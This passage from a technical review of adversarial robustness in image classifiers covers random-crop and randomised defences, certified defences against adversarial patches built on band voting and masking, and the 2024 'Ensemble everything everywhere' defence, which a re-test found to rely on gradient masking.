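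If r of the K views each have margin m, the budget is r times larger. Averaging then helps against an L2 attacker only if r is greater than √K. Against an L∞ attacker it never helps, and it hurts unless all the views contain the evidence. The table applies this to the earlier example of four separate views, where m was 0.02.

| Views with evidence | L∞ budget needed | L2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
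| One, used alone | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| One of four, averaged | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Two of four, averaged | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Three of four, averaged | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| All four, averaged | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The calculation assumes that views without evidence react to a perturbation as strongly as views that contain evidence. If they didn't react at all, averaging would shrink the margin and the gradient by the same factor, so the budget would not change.

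How the model pools its views also matters. A classifier that answers "white" if the brightest pixel is further from grey than the darkest one is also fully invariant to position. To fool it, an attacker has to dim the white dot to about 0.5 and darken another pixel to about −0.5, an L2 change of 0.71 regardless of image size. The fall to 1/√d therefore comes from averaging, which makes the classifier sensitive to every pixel, and an invariant classifier can avoid most of that fall. A glimpse model that relies on its most confident view works somewhat like this rule.

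### Invariance and robustness in trained networks

In Singla and colleagues' most controlled test on real images, the networks differed only in the amount of padding around the picture. Each had one convolutional layer, with filters as wide as the 28-pixel MNIST digits. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Adding 28 pixels of padding let the filters slide across the whole picture, which raised the share of shifted images that kept their label from 18% to 98%. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks.

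Fully connected networks were also more robust than invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, though their clean accuracy was similar. These attacks used only ten PGD steps and one random restart, so longer attacks might change the gap.

Larger networks also tended to be more robust when they were less invariant to shifts. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave shifted images the same label 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for the ResNets. AlexNet was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the perturbation budget grew. On ImageNet, it was again less invariant and more robust than newer convolutional networks, and the two vision transformers were more robust than the two ResNets. But these networks differ in many other ways, and Singla and colleagues say they lack a firm theoretical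 basis for comparing the networks' invariance. The padding experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, though only for a small network on simple images.

Invariance can also increase robustness, as it did on two of their synthetic datasets. The table gives the average L2 change needed to fool each network when each class contained 50 patterns.

| Patterns | Fully connected | Invariant convolutional |
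|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

A shifted wave is still a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so it adds nothing new to the class. But shifted copies of a random pattern spread in many new directions and may come close to the other class. A further experiment suggested that the margin between the classes matters more than the number of directions. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it reduces this margin.

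Training may also make a model robust in many views at once. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used adversarial training with perturbations designed to still work after changes such as shifts and rotations. Robustness improved by 2.5% on MNIST, 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on a restricted version of ImageNet. These gains are modest, but they show that making a model insensitive to such changes doesn't always conflict with making it harder to attack.

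### Random crops as a defence

If a model's answers still depend on where it looks, choosing the fixation points at random might protect it, because the attacker can't know which crops it will use. Guo, Rana and colleagues tested random cropping and rescaling in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), among other transformations applied to images before classification. Cropping performed well against adversarial perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. They thought this might be partly because the network had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images.

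Athalye and colleagues then attacked the cropping defence directly. Their version of the defence takes 30 random 90 by 90 pixel crops from a 299 by 299 image, each about 9% of the image, and classifies the image by majority vote. The attack used EOT, averaging the loss over 30 random crops at each of 1,000 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet images.

However, the attack budget was large, with a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps on the usual scale, so the result doesn't show how much random crops would help against a smaller perturbation. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also found that attacks tuned to each defence defeated random cropping and two other randomised methods.

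Even EOT was largely unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack with only one random crop per step and a much smaller step size, and it still succeeded on 99% of images. The table compares the number of gradients computed per image with and without EOT. The rotation test used an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Gradients, with EOT | Success | Gradients, without EOT | Success |
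|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 30 random crops | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random rotation by up to 90° | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

An attack that takes many small steps uses many different crops, so their effects average out. EOT, which averages over several random draws at each step, was more useful against strong random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

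Liu and colleagues tested their randomised system with a 25-step attack, which may be too short to average out the randomness. Their test may therefore understate what a longer attack could do, even without EOT.

Sometimes an attacker can avoid random draws. In *May the Noise be with you* (2023), the attacker has an exact formula for a loss that accounts for the model's random noise. Using this loss, the attacker could fool a randomised MNIST model almost as easily as an unprotected one.

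### Why tolerance to randomness weakens the defence

If a defender uses random crops, a model that often gives different answers for different crops will make more mistakes on clean images. Training the model on random crops makes its answers more consistent, but the attacker then has less need to know which crop it will use.

Gao and colleagues make the argument precise for perfect invariance. Let F be the classifier and t a random transformation, such as a crop around a random fixation point. If F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every t, the equality also holds for attacked images, so the transformation gives no protection. This argument is about the extra protection from the randomness, whereas Singla and colleagues studied how invariance affects the robustness of the network itself.

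The illustration in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* uses a single number as the input. It averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier checks its sign. The attacker can change the number by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the classifier worse until its decision boundary moves from 0 to 1. A majority vote over many random draws then makes the classifier's answers completely stable. The first two columns of figures come from the paper's appendix, and the last column is their product.

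| Classifier | Correct before attack | Share of these that survive | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. On this measure, the defence seems to help at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier learns to tolerate the randomness. On the more usual measure, in the last column, the defence never helps at this budget. It seems to help on the first measure only because the classifier gets fewer answers right before the attack.

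They found a similar pattern with BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, such as blurring, swirling and adding noise. They used up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Further training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

On CIFAR-10, they tested networks with random noise before and after training them on noisy images. The targeted attack used an L∞ budget of 8/255, 100 PGD steps and 20 draws per step.

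| Noise level | Clean accuracy before | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

At a noise level of 1.00, the untrained model did no better than random guessing. The attack failed completely, but that robustness isn't useful because the model couldn't classify clean images. Training made the model useful but also vulnerable to the attack.

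After training on random noise, the network resisted the attack better than the theory might suggest. The attack succeeded on 63% of attempts at the lowest noise level and 12% at the highest, though clean accuracy also fell. One possible reason is that training on noise made the network itself more robust, even if the noise adds no protection at test time.

Gao and colleagues' argument rules out a benefit from combining views only if the model is perfectly invariant to where it looks. R-Blur's results suggest that combining views may help when it isn't, since R-Blur was more robust with five fixation points than with one. Its network was trained with random fixation points, but each view was sharp in a different place, so the views weren't interchangeable.

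### Attackers with few queries and attackers who keep trying

Randomness can still hinder an attacker who doesn't have the model and has to learn from its answers. Gao and colleagues accept this for attackers who can send only a limited number of queries. Gao repeats the point in slides for a talk on the paper.

The less sensitive a model is to where it looks, the fewer extra queries an attacker needs to average out the randomness of its fixations. Suppose the loss varies between random fixation points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker wants to detect a change to the image that raises the average loss by 0.05. Averaging n queries reduces the random error to 0.5/√n, so it takes 100 queries to bring the error down to 0.05. If the model is less sensitive and the standard deviation is only 0.1, four queries are enough.

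An attacker can avoid these queries by working out which transformations the model uses and averaging over them on a copy of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes the same problem in software that detects malicious files. The number of common ways to prepare a file for a classifier is limited, so attackers can often approximate the one a system uses. The paper proposes encrypting the data with a secret key before classification. A glimpse model could similarly keep its fixation points secret, but an attacker could still look for a perturbation that works at most of the possible points.

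Randomness can even help an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a perturbation fools a model at only 10% of its random fixation points. If the model uses one new point for each query, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. A model that averages over many fixation points would probably give the right answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, and testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

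Averaging over enough random views makes a model almost deterministic. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average over all possible draws is a fixed function of the image. Attackers and defenders often estimate this average from only 10 to 30 draws, so an attack that seems to succeed may have done so only by chance. The paper therefore recommends testing a perturbation on many more draws before counting it as a success.

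Gao and colleagues suggest choosing randomly between parts of a task that don't share weaknesses, such as separate regions of an image. The model would have to recognise the object from each region alone, and the attacker would have to disrupt every region. An attacker who can alter only one small area can't do this, but an L∞ attacker can, without a larger budget.

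## Can voting over partial views guarantee resistance to a local patch?

Yes, if the attacker can change only one small region, the model fixes its views in advance, and each view shows only part of the image. Views that don't include the patch stay the same wherever the attacker puts it. If enough of them vote for the right class, no patch of that size can change the result.

Such a guarantee is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst-case patch of the stated size, whereas robust accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit.

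### Counting the votes a patch can change

The simplest certificate of this kind comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their most successful version uses vertical bands of an image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and a band 4 pixels wide can start at any column, wrapping around to the left edge if necessary, which gives 32 overlapping bands. For each band, the method replaces the rest of the image with a "no data" value unlike any real colour, and a network classifies what remains. The results are counted as votes, and the class with the most votes wins.

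Suppose a patch is m pixels wide and its left edge is at column i. A band of width b overlaps the patch only if the band starts between columns i − b + 1 and i + m − 1. That range contains m + b − 1 columns, so with bands 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide overlaps at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. The pixels in the other 24 are unchanged, so their votes are too.

In the worst case, all eight touched bands had voted for the right class and the patch makes them vote for the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, however strongly the patch affects the band, which wouldn't be true of averaged logits. The answer is therefore certain if

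lead > 2(m + b − 1)

which is 16 in this example.

| Votes, fox to dog | Lead | Worst case with a patch | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | Only if ties go to fox |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | No |

An image without a certificate may still resist the patch, because the condition uses only the vote totals. If the nine dog votes in the last row are spread evenly across the picture, any eight neighbouring bands include at least two of them. A patch can then switch at most six fox votes, so fox still wins by 17 to 15. Checking each patch position separately would certify this image.

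Levine and Feizi call the method derandomized because it uses every band instead of a random sample. A random sample gives only a probabilistic certificate, with a safety margin for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, using every band raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

They also let a band vote for several classes, or for none if no logit passes a threshold. Each band the patch touches can still change a class's total by at most one, so the bound holds. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many bands of a digit image are completely black and would otherwise cast arbitrary votes. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

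### The price of narrow views

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5 by 5 pixel patches. An earlier certified defence had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3%. Levine and Feizi's method was much less accurate on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9% against 42 by 42 pixel patches.

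A narrow band often shows too little of the object. Wider bands are easier to classify, but a patch touches more of them. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can change 50 votes if the bands are 19 pixels wide, and 68 if they are 37 pixels wide. With only two classes, the winner would need at least 163 of the 224 votes in the first case and 181 in the second to guarantee that the patch can't change the result.

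In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the voting rule but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer can skip tokens that contain no visible pixels, and its attention connects distant parts of the image from the first layer. With 19-pixel bands and a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, certified accuracy was 18.3% for a ResNet-50, 31.6% for a transformer of similar size, and 38.3% for a larger transformer, ViT-B. Widening ViT-B's bands to 37 pixels at test time raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. The wider bands evidently produced larger vote leads, which made up for the stricter condition.

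Voting also takes more computation, since the network has to classify every band. An ordinary ResNet-50 processed 1,024 images in 0.67 seconds, but the version with 19-pixel bands took 149.5 seconds. ViT-B took 31.5 seconds, and using only every tenth band cut its time to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy.

### Hiding the patch instead

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reverses the design by using views that each show nearly the whole picture and hide one region behind a mask. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them completely hides any patch of the assumed size. Because each view keeps almost all of the image, clean accuracy stays close to that of an undefended model.

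A simple majority vote would fail, because most of the views still contain the patch. With 36 masks, perhaps only one hides it, and the attacker may control the classifier's answers for the other 35. *PatchCleanser* uses a second round of masking to find the answer that the patch can't have influenced.

The first round collects one label per mask. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it adds every possible second mask, one at a time, to each view whose label differs from the majority. If a view's label never changes, the method returns that label. If each of these views changes label under at least one second mask, the method returns the majority label.

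An image has a certificate if the network labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. This is enough because some mask M hides the patch, so the view through M contains no adversarial pixels and gets the right label. If all the first-round labels agree, they are therefore all right. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because adding M removes the patch and brings back the right label. If the label from M is in the minority, it passes the second round. If it is in the majority, the method returns that label, either by default or from another view.

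On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, *PatchCleanser* has 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy. Checking every pair of masks takes a lot of computation, because 36 masks produce 36 views with one mask and 630 with two, or 666 in total. Running the method on a clean image takes less computation, because it can stop after the first round if the labels agree.

The number of images that a voting or masking rule can certify also depends on how well the network classifies masked pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied *PatchCleanser* to traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, certified accuracy was 1.7% and 4.8% for the two architectures tested. Training that prepared the networks for masks raised it to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and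 2.4 percentage points.

### A higher figure with a gap in the proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the picture. The method uses one round of masks, placed so that k of them hide any given patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, the method returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class.

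The published proofs cover the placement of the masks, but they don't show that this voting rule returns the right label. An adaptive attacker may defeat it. Suppose there are 30 masks, and the six that hide the patch give the correct label, fox. If the attacker changes the other 24 answers to dog, fox has exactly six votes and wins. But if the attacker changes only 23 and leaves one as fox, fox has seven votes. No class then has exactly six, so the method returns dog. Xiang and colleagues had already warned that when an attacker can manipulate some of the answers, one round of masking doesn't reveal which ones to trust. The claimed 75.5% therefore hasn't been established as a lower limit.

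The saving in computation is also uncertain. The number of views grows only linearly with the number of masks, but by the paper's formula, six-fold coverage with 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch takes 1,176 masks. That is more than the 666 views that *PatchCleanser* needs with 36 masks.

### Certifying an image that may already be attacked

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a deployed model may receive an image that already contains a patch. Band voting can handle this because its bound works in both directions. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the received image has a lead of more than 16, the original has the same winner, since the two differ by at most one patch. *PatchCleanser*'s certificate doesn't work this way. When a patch has changed the network's answer on the full image, the masked views can't all agree with that answer.

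Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend masking to this case in *MRCert*, which checks up to four masks at once. They compared it with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to *PatchCleanser*. In one test, they attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-pixel patches. Of the pictures that fooled the undefended network, *MRCert* returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8%, while PatchCURE couldn't certify any. On clean images, PatchCURE had the higher certified accuracy, 53.4% against 39.5%.

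The table gives ImageNet results for patches covering about 2% of the picture. The figures for band voting with a ResNet come from Salman and colleagues, who list them for Levine and Feizi's original method.

| Method | What each view shows | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, ResNet | One narrow band | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Band voting, ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | One band | 73.2% | 38.2% |
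| *MRCert* | All but the masked regions | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | All but the masked regions | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| *PatchCleanser* | All but one or two masked regions | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| *CertMask* | All but one masked region | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |

### Two patches, or noise everywhere

All these certificates assume a maximum patch size and, usually, a single patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that real damage, for example in medical images, may be irregular or spread over several regions. In the 32-band example, two separate patches can together touch 16 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 32, and even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 32.

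Noise spread over the whole image is worse still. It touches every band, so all 32 votes can change and the lead would have to exceed 64. The bound therefore gives no guarantee against L∞ perturbations, however small.

Levine and Feizi also tested this case by adding faint noise to 500 CIFAR-10 images with an iterative L∞ attack. They computed the attack on a version of the model that outputs probabilities, because votes have no useful gradient. Despite its resistance to patches, the band-voting model was somewhat less accurate under this attack than an undefended network.

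### When a patch can move the gaze

A glimpse model can use the same proof if its fixation points are fixed and each glimpse votes separately. For example, four 96-pixel glimpses in the corners of a 224-pixel picture have 32-pixel gaps between them. A 32-pixel patch can touch only one glimpse, and changing that glimpse's vote reduces the lead by at most two, so the lead must exceed two. A unanimous vote for fox therefore has a certificate, but a vote of three to one doesn't, because the patch could make it two to two.

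Few of the models described so far meet these conditions. The five plain crops that Vuyyuru and colleagues averaged all contain the centre of the picture, so a patch there appears in every view. In a recurrent model, a single patched glimpse can alter everything the network computes afterwards. Any glimpse of the whole image also includes the patch.

A learned policy also invalidates the vote count. The proof assumes that views that miss the patch stay the same, which is true only if the patch can't change where those views are taken. This is an inference from the proof, and the work on the certified defences above doesn't test it on a glimpse model.

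Suppose four glimpses of a clean picture all vote for fox, and an attacker then adds a patch that lies only in the first glimpse. The patch changes that vote and the features that the policy uses to choose the second fixation point. The second glimpse then lands on undergrowth, which the classifier labels dog even though it contains no adversarial pixels. The third and fourth glimpses can go wrong in the same way, so a patch that appears in one view can change all four votes.

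If the patch first appears in glimpse t of K, only the t − 1 earlier votes are safe. If the policy starts with a glance at the whole image, no votes are safe. The number of glimpses that contain the patch therefore no longer limits how many votes it can change, though this doesn't prove that a patch can always redirect the model.

The simplest remedy is to use the same fixation points for every image. Random fixation points also work if their distribution doesn't depend on the image, although the certificate is then probabilistic unless the model evaluates every possible point.

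A learned policy could keep a certificate if its choices were limited. Suppose it must pick nine different points from a fixed grid of 20, and each glimpse votes separately. Suppose also that a patch can touch at most three of the 20 possible glimpses, and that the classifier is wrong at only one other point on the clean image. Then at most four of the nine votes are wrong, whichever points the policy picks, so the correct class has a majority. Testers would have to classify all 20 glimpses to establish this, but the model would still classify only nine when running. However, the classifier has to be right almost everywhere on the grid, while a learned policy is most useful when only a few places contain the evidence.

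Alternatively, the model could certify the policy's own choices, for instance by putting each fixation point to a vote over bands and accepting the winner only if its lead is large enough. A patch then couldn't change the sequence of fixations, and the original count would apply to the glimpses. But one uncertified choice would leave every later glimpse unprotected, and a band vote for each fixation would use much of the computation that glimpses are meant to save.

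Robotics has a close parallel, because a robot's actions change what its cameras show next. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that a certificate for one decision doesn't cover the observations that follow from it. Their defence therefore checks every decision and certifies a run only if all of them pass. An action computed with one mask passes only if adding any second mask changes it by no more than a tolerance set on clean runs. This guarantees only that each action is close to one computed without the patch. Guaranteeing that the robot completes its task requires a further assumption about how it performs with masked images.

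*VLAGuard* (2026) also reports that once a patch captures a robot model's attention, the model often stays fixed on it over later steps, so errors accumulate. S3TA's attention could also be drawn to a perturbed background, but a robot's camera may keep the patch in view for a whole task. Training can help a policy handle this without providing a bound. *Embodied Active Defense* trains its camera policy on observations that contain patches, which lowers the expected loss but doesn't rule out a patch that misdirects the camera.

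## Did the 2024 claim that combining many altered views gives robustness survive re-testing?

The claim mostly did not survive re-testing. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that a network that classifies several altered copies of an image at once could match or beat the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. Unlike band voting, the method had no proof of robustness, only measured accuracy under a standard set of attacks. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) tested it with an attack designed for this defence. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. These are corrected figures, because the first version of the re-test had a serious error.

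### Four copies of one picture

Fort gave his reasons in a blog post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024). People and networks agree about almost all ordinary pictures, but an attacker searches for the rare images on which they disagree. Adversarial training corrects these disagreements one at a time, and Fort doubted that this could work for larger images and more classes. He saw the problem as a small version of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Since people don't seem to fall for adversarial perturbations, he looked for something human vision does differently.

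One difference is that people never classify a single still frame. Even when someone stares at a point, the eye makes tiny involuntary movements of about 2 to 100 minutes of arc, called microsaccades. The centre of the eye can resolve about one minute of arc, so the smallest movement shifts the picture by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that these movements keep the image from fading by refreshing the light-sensitive cells. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust.

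Their model imitates this with a stack of four copies of the picture. It shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, then enlarges these small copies back to full size and stacks them with the original. It shifts each of the four copies by up to 3 pixels, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and the balance between colour and grey. Each copy has three channels, for red, green and blue, so the stack has twelve. The network's first layer takes in all twelve together, and the network learns during training how to combine them, rather than making a separate prediction for each copy.

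### CrossMax, a rule for pooling predictions

The second part of the defence pools predictions from different layers of the same network, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call a self-ensemble. They attached a small linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final answer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on later ones. Pooling the layers should therefore force an attacker to fool many of them at once. However, Yang and colleagues had already shown with their ensembles that low transfer of attacks between members is only weak evidence that a joint attack will fail.

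Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer decide the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, takes its idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. If zᵢ꜀ is the logit that predictor i gives to class c, the rule has three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any predictor gave that class.
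3. Score each class by the median of its results across the predictors.

The class with the highest score is the prediction. In the example below, an attacker has fooled layer C. Each cell lists the numbers for fox, dog and wolf, in that order.

| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| B | 3, 0, 1 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| C (fooled) | 1, 9, 2 | −8, 0, −7 | −8, 0, −5 |
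| Pooled | Average: 2.7, 3.7, 1.3 | – | Median: 0, −2, −1 |

Averaging gives dog and CrossMax gives fox. CrossMax would still give fox if layer C's dog logit were 900.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan added the second step so that a class can't win because of a high score from just one predictor, but the step favours any consistent scores, even low ones. If all three layers scored wolf exactly 2 below their top class, step 2 would raise all of wolf's results to 0, and wolf would tie with fox. The order of the steps also matters. In a test with ten separate ResNet-18 networks and an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 22% with both steps in this order, 0% with the order reversed, and 4% with neither step.

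When CrossMax pools layers instead of separate networks, it uses a high-ranked score for each class, such as the third highest, rather than the median. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, and the median would give the early layers too much influence.

### The robustness they reported

Training took little compute. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it on CIFAR images for a few passes at a very low learning rate. A higher rate could give equally good clean accuracy but little robustness. Their best model applies CrossMax twice, first to the layers of each network and then to three such networks trained separately. They also trained versions on images perturbed by a single-step attack, a light form of adversarial training.

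The models were tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, using its version for models with random components and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of copies only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Stack, layers pooled | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Stack, three checkpoints pooled | 91.06% | 67.97% | 66.63% | 47.66% |
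| Stack, three self-ensembles pooled | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore claimed to roughly match them on CIFAR-10 and beat them by about 5 points on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training added to their own method, they claimed leads of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on CIFAR-100.

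These comparisons were less reliable than they looked. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so 78.13% means 100 correct answers. The standard error is nearly 4 points, almost as large as the claimed lead.

The paper's separate results for the two attacks in the set are lower than its headline figures. For the best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, the lower of the two is 37.32%, compared with a headline of 48.16%. At 37.32%, the model would trail the leader by 5 points instead of beating it by 5. The gap probably arises because Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network. The model then draws new noise and new shifts, so it can correctly classify some images that fooled it during the attack. Neither figure is obviously the right one, because a model with random noise and shifts sometimes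 makes mistakes even without an attack.

The row with three checkpoints is the oddest. Checkpoints are snapshots of one network near the end of a single training run, so they should share nearly all their weaknesses. In the linear calculation, averaging views with identical gradients adds no protection. Yet pooling them raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found "somewhat surprising". One explanation is that CrossMax made the model harder to evaluate without making it much harder to fool.

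They checked whether CrossMax was hiding gradients by accident. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, they replaced the high-ranked result in step 3 with an ordinary average. Accuracy under attack was 58% with the full rule and between 39% and 48% with an average, excluding versions that used step 2 alone or before step 1. They concluded that CrossMax was very probably not hiding gradients by accident. But every version in this test kept the random noise and shifts, which can mislead an attack by themselves.

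### Attacks that looked like apples

The other evidence was that attacks on the stacked model produced recognisable things, whereas perturbations against ordinary networks look like noise. With a large budget of up to 128/255, an attack targeting "apple" added an edge down the middle of a pear and turned it into two apples. Another turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if attacks on a model usually make sense to people, the model will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues thought many readers would find these pictures even more convincing than the accuracy figures.

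However, the same paper's last experiments give a reason to doubt the link. They used ordinary pretrained networks with none of the new defences. The attacks built the perturbation from several resolutions and added random noise and shifts during the search, and they also produced recognisable pictures, including Cambridge buildings, a sailing boat and a geyser. A recognisable result can therefore come from the attacker's search method, and it doesn't prove that faint, meaningless perturbations would fail.

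### Why the gradients misled the first attacks

Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, in the defence. They traced it to the random alterations and the way the model pools its predictions.

The CrossMax example shows how pooling can do this. Fox scores exactly 0 as long as layers A and B both rank it first. A small change to the picture can therefore lower layer B's confidence in fox without changing fox's score, so the gradient doesn't show that the attack is making progress. Dog's score of −2 comes from layer A alone. Layer B doesn't affect it until B's own result for dog rises above −2, when the gradient switches abruptly from A to B.

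Using the third-highest result can shrink the gradient further. If at least three layers rank fox first and at least three others rank dog first, both classes score exactly 0, with zero gradient.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded the switching as a strength because the attacker's target keeps changing. It does hinder an attacker who follows the exact gradient, but an attacker can instead use BPDA, with a plain average of the layers' logits as the smooth substitute, and EOT to handle the random alterations. The version of AutoAttack in the original tests allows for randomness, but it was not designed for CrossMax, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not adapt it to their model.

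### An error in the re-test

The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, put the defence's accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why that figure was wrong. The attack altered each picture over up to 20 rounds. It limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. When Fort reran the code, the total change was about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is enough noise to obscure the picture.

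Fort found the problem shortly before NeurIPS 2024, where he and Lakshminarayanan had a poster at a workshop on adversarial machine learning. Zhang agreed with him on 10 December, and Tramèr, the re-test's senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

The corrected version appeared in February 2025, with Schlarmann, Croce and Hein as additional authors. With the budget properly enforced, Zhang and colleagues still reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They used only 100 test images, so the true figures for this attack could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. Even 22% is far below the 62% and 48% accuracy measured under the original attacks.

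CrossMax may contribute little to the robustness that remains. In the original paper, the stack of copies without any pooling kept 21.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.28% on CIFAR-100 under the more damaging of the two listed attacks. Against the corrected attack, the complete defence did no better on CIFAR-10 and about the same on CIFAR-100. The models and test images weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

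### Fort's defence of the defence

Fort objects that the re-test used a quick demonstration model from a public notebook. He ran his own attack, within the proper budget, on a stronger model that pools all 54 layers he had fitted with classifiers, and reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. His note came out before the corrected re-test, so he was responding to the near-zero figure, not the 14%.

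The objection to the choice of model is reasonable, and the re-test also left out the versions with adversarial training. But the re-test's 20% is an upper limit, and it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper.

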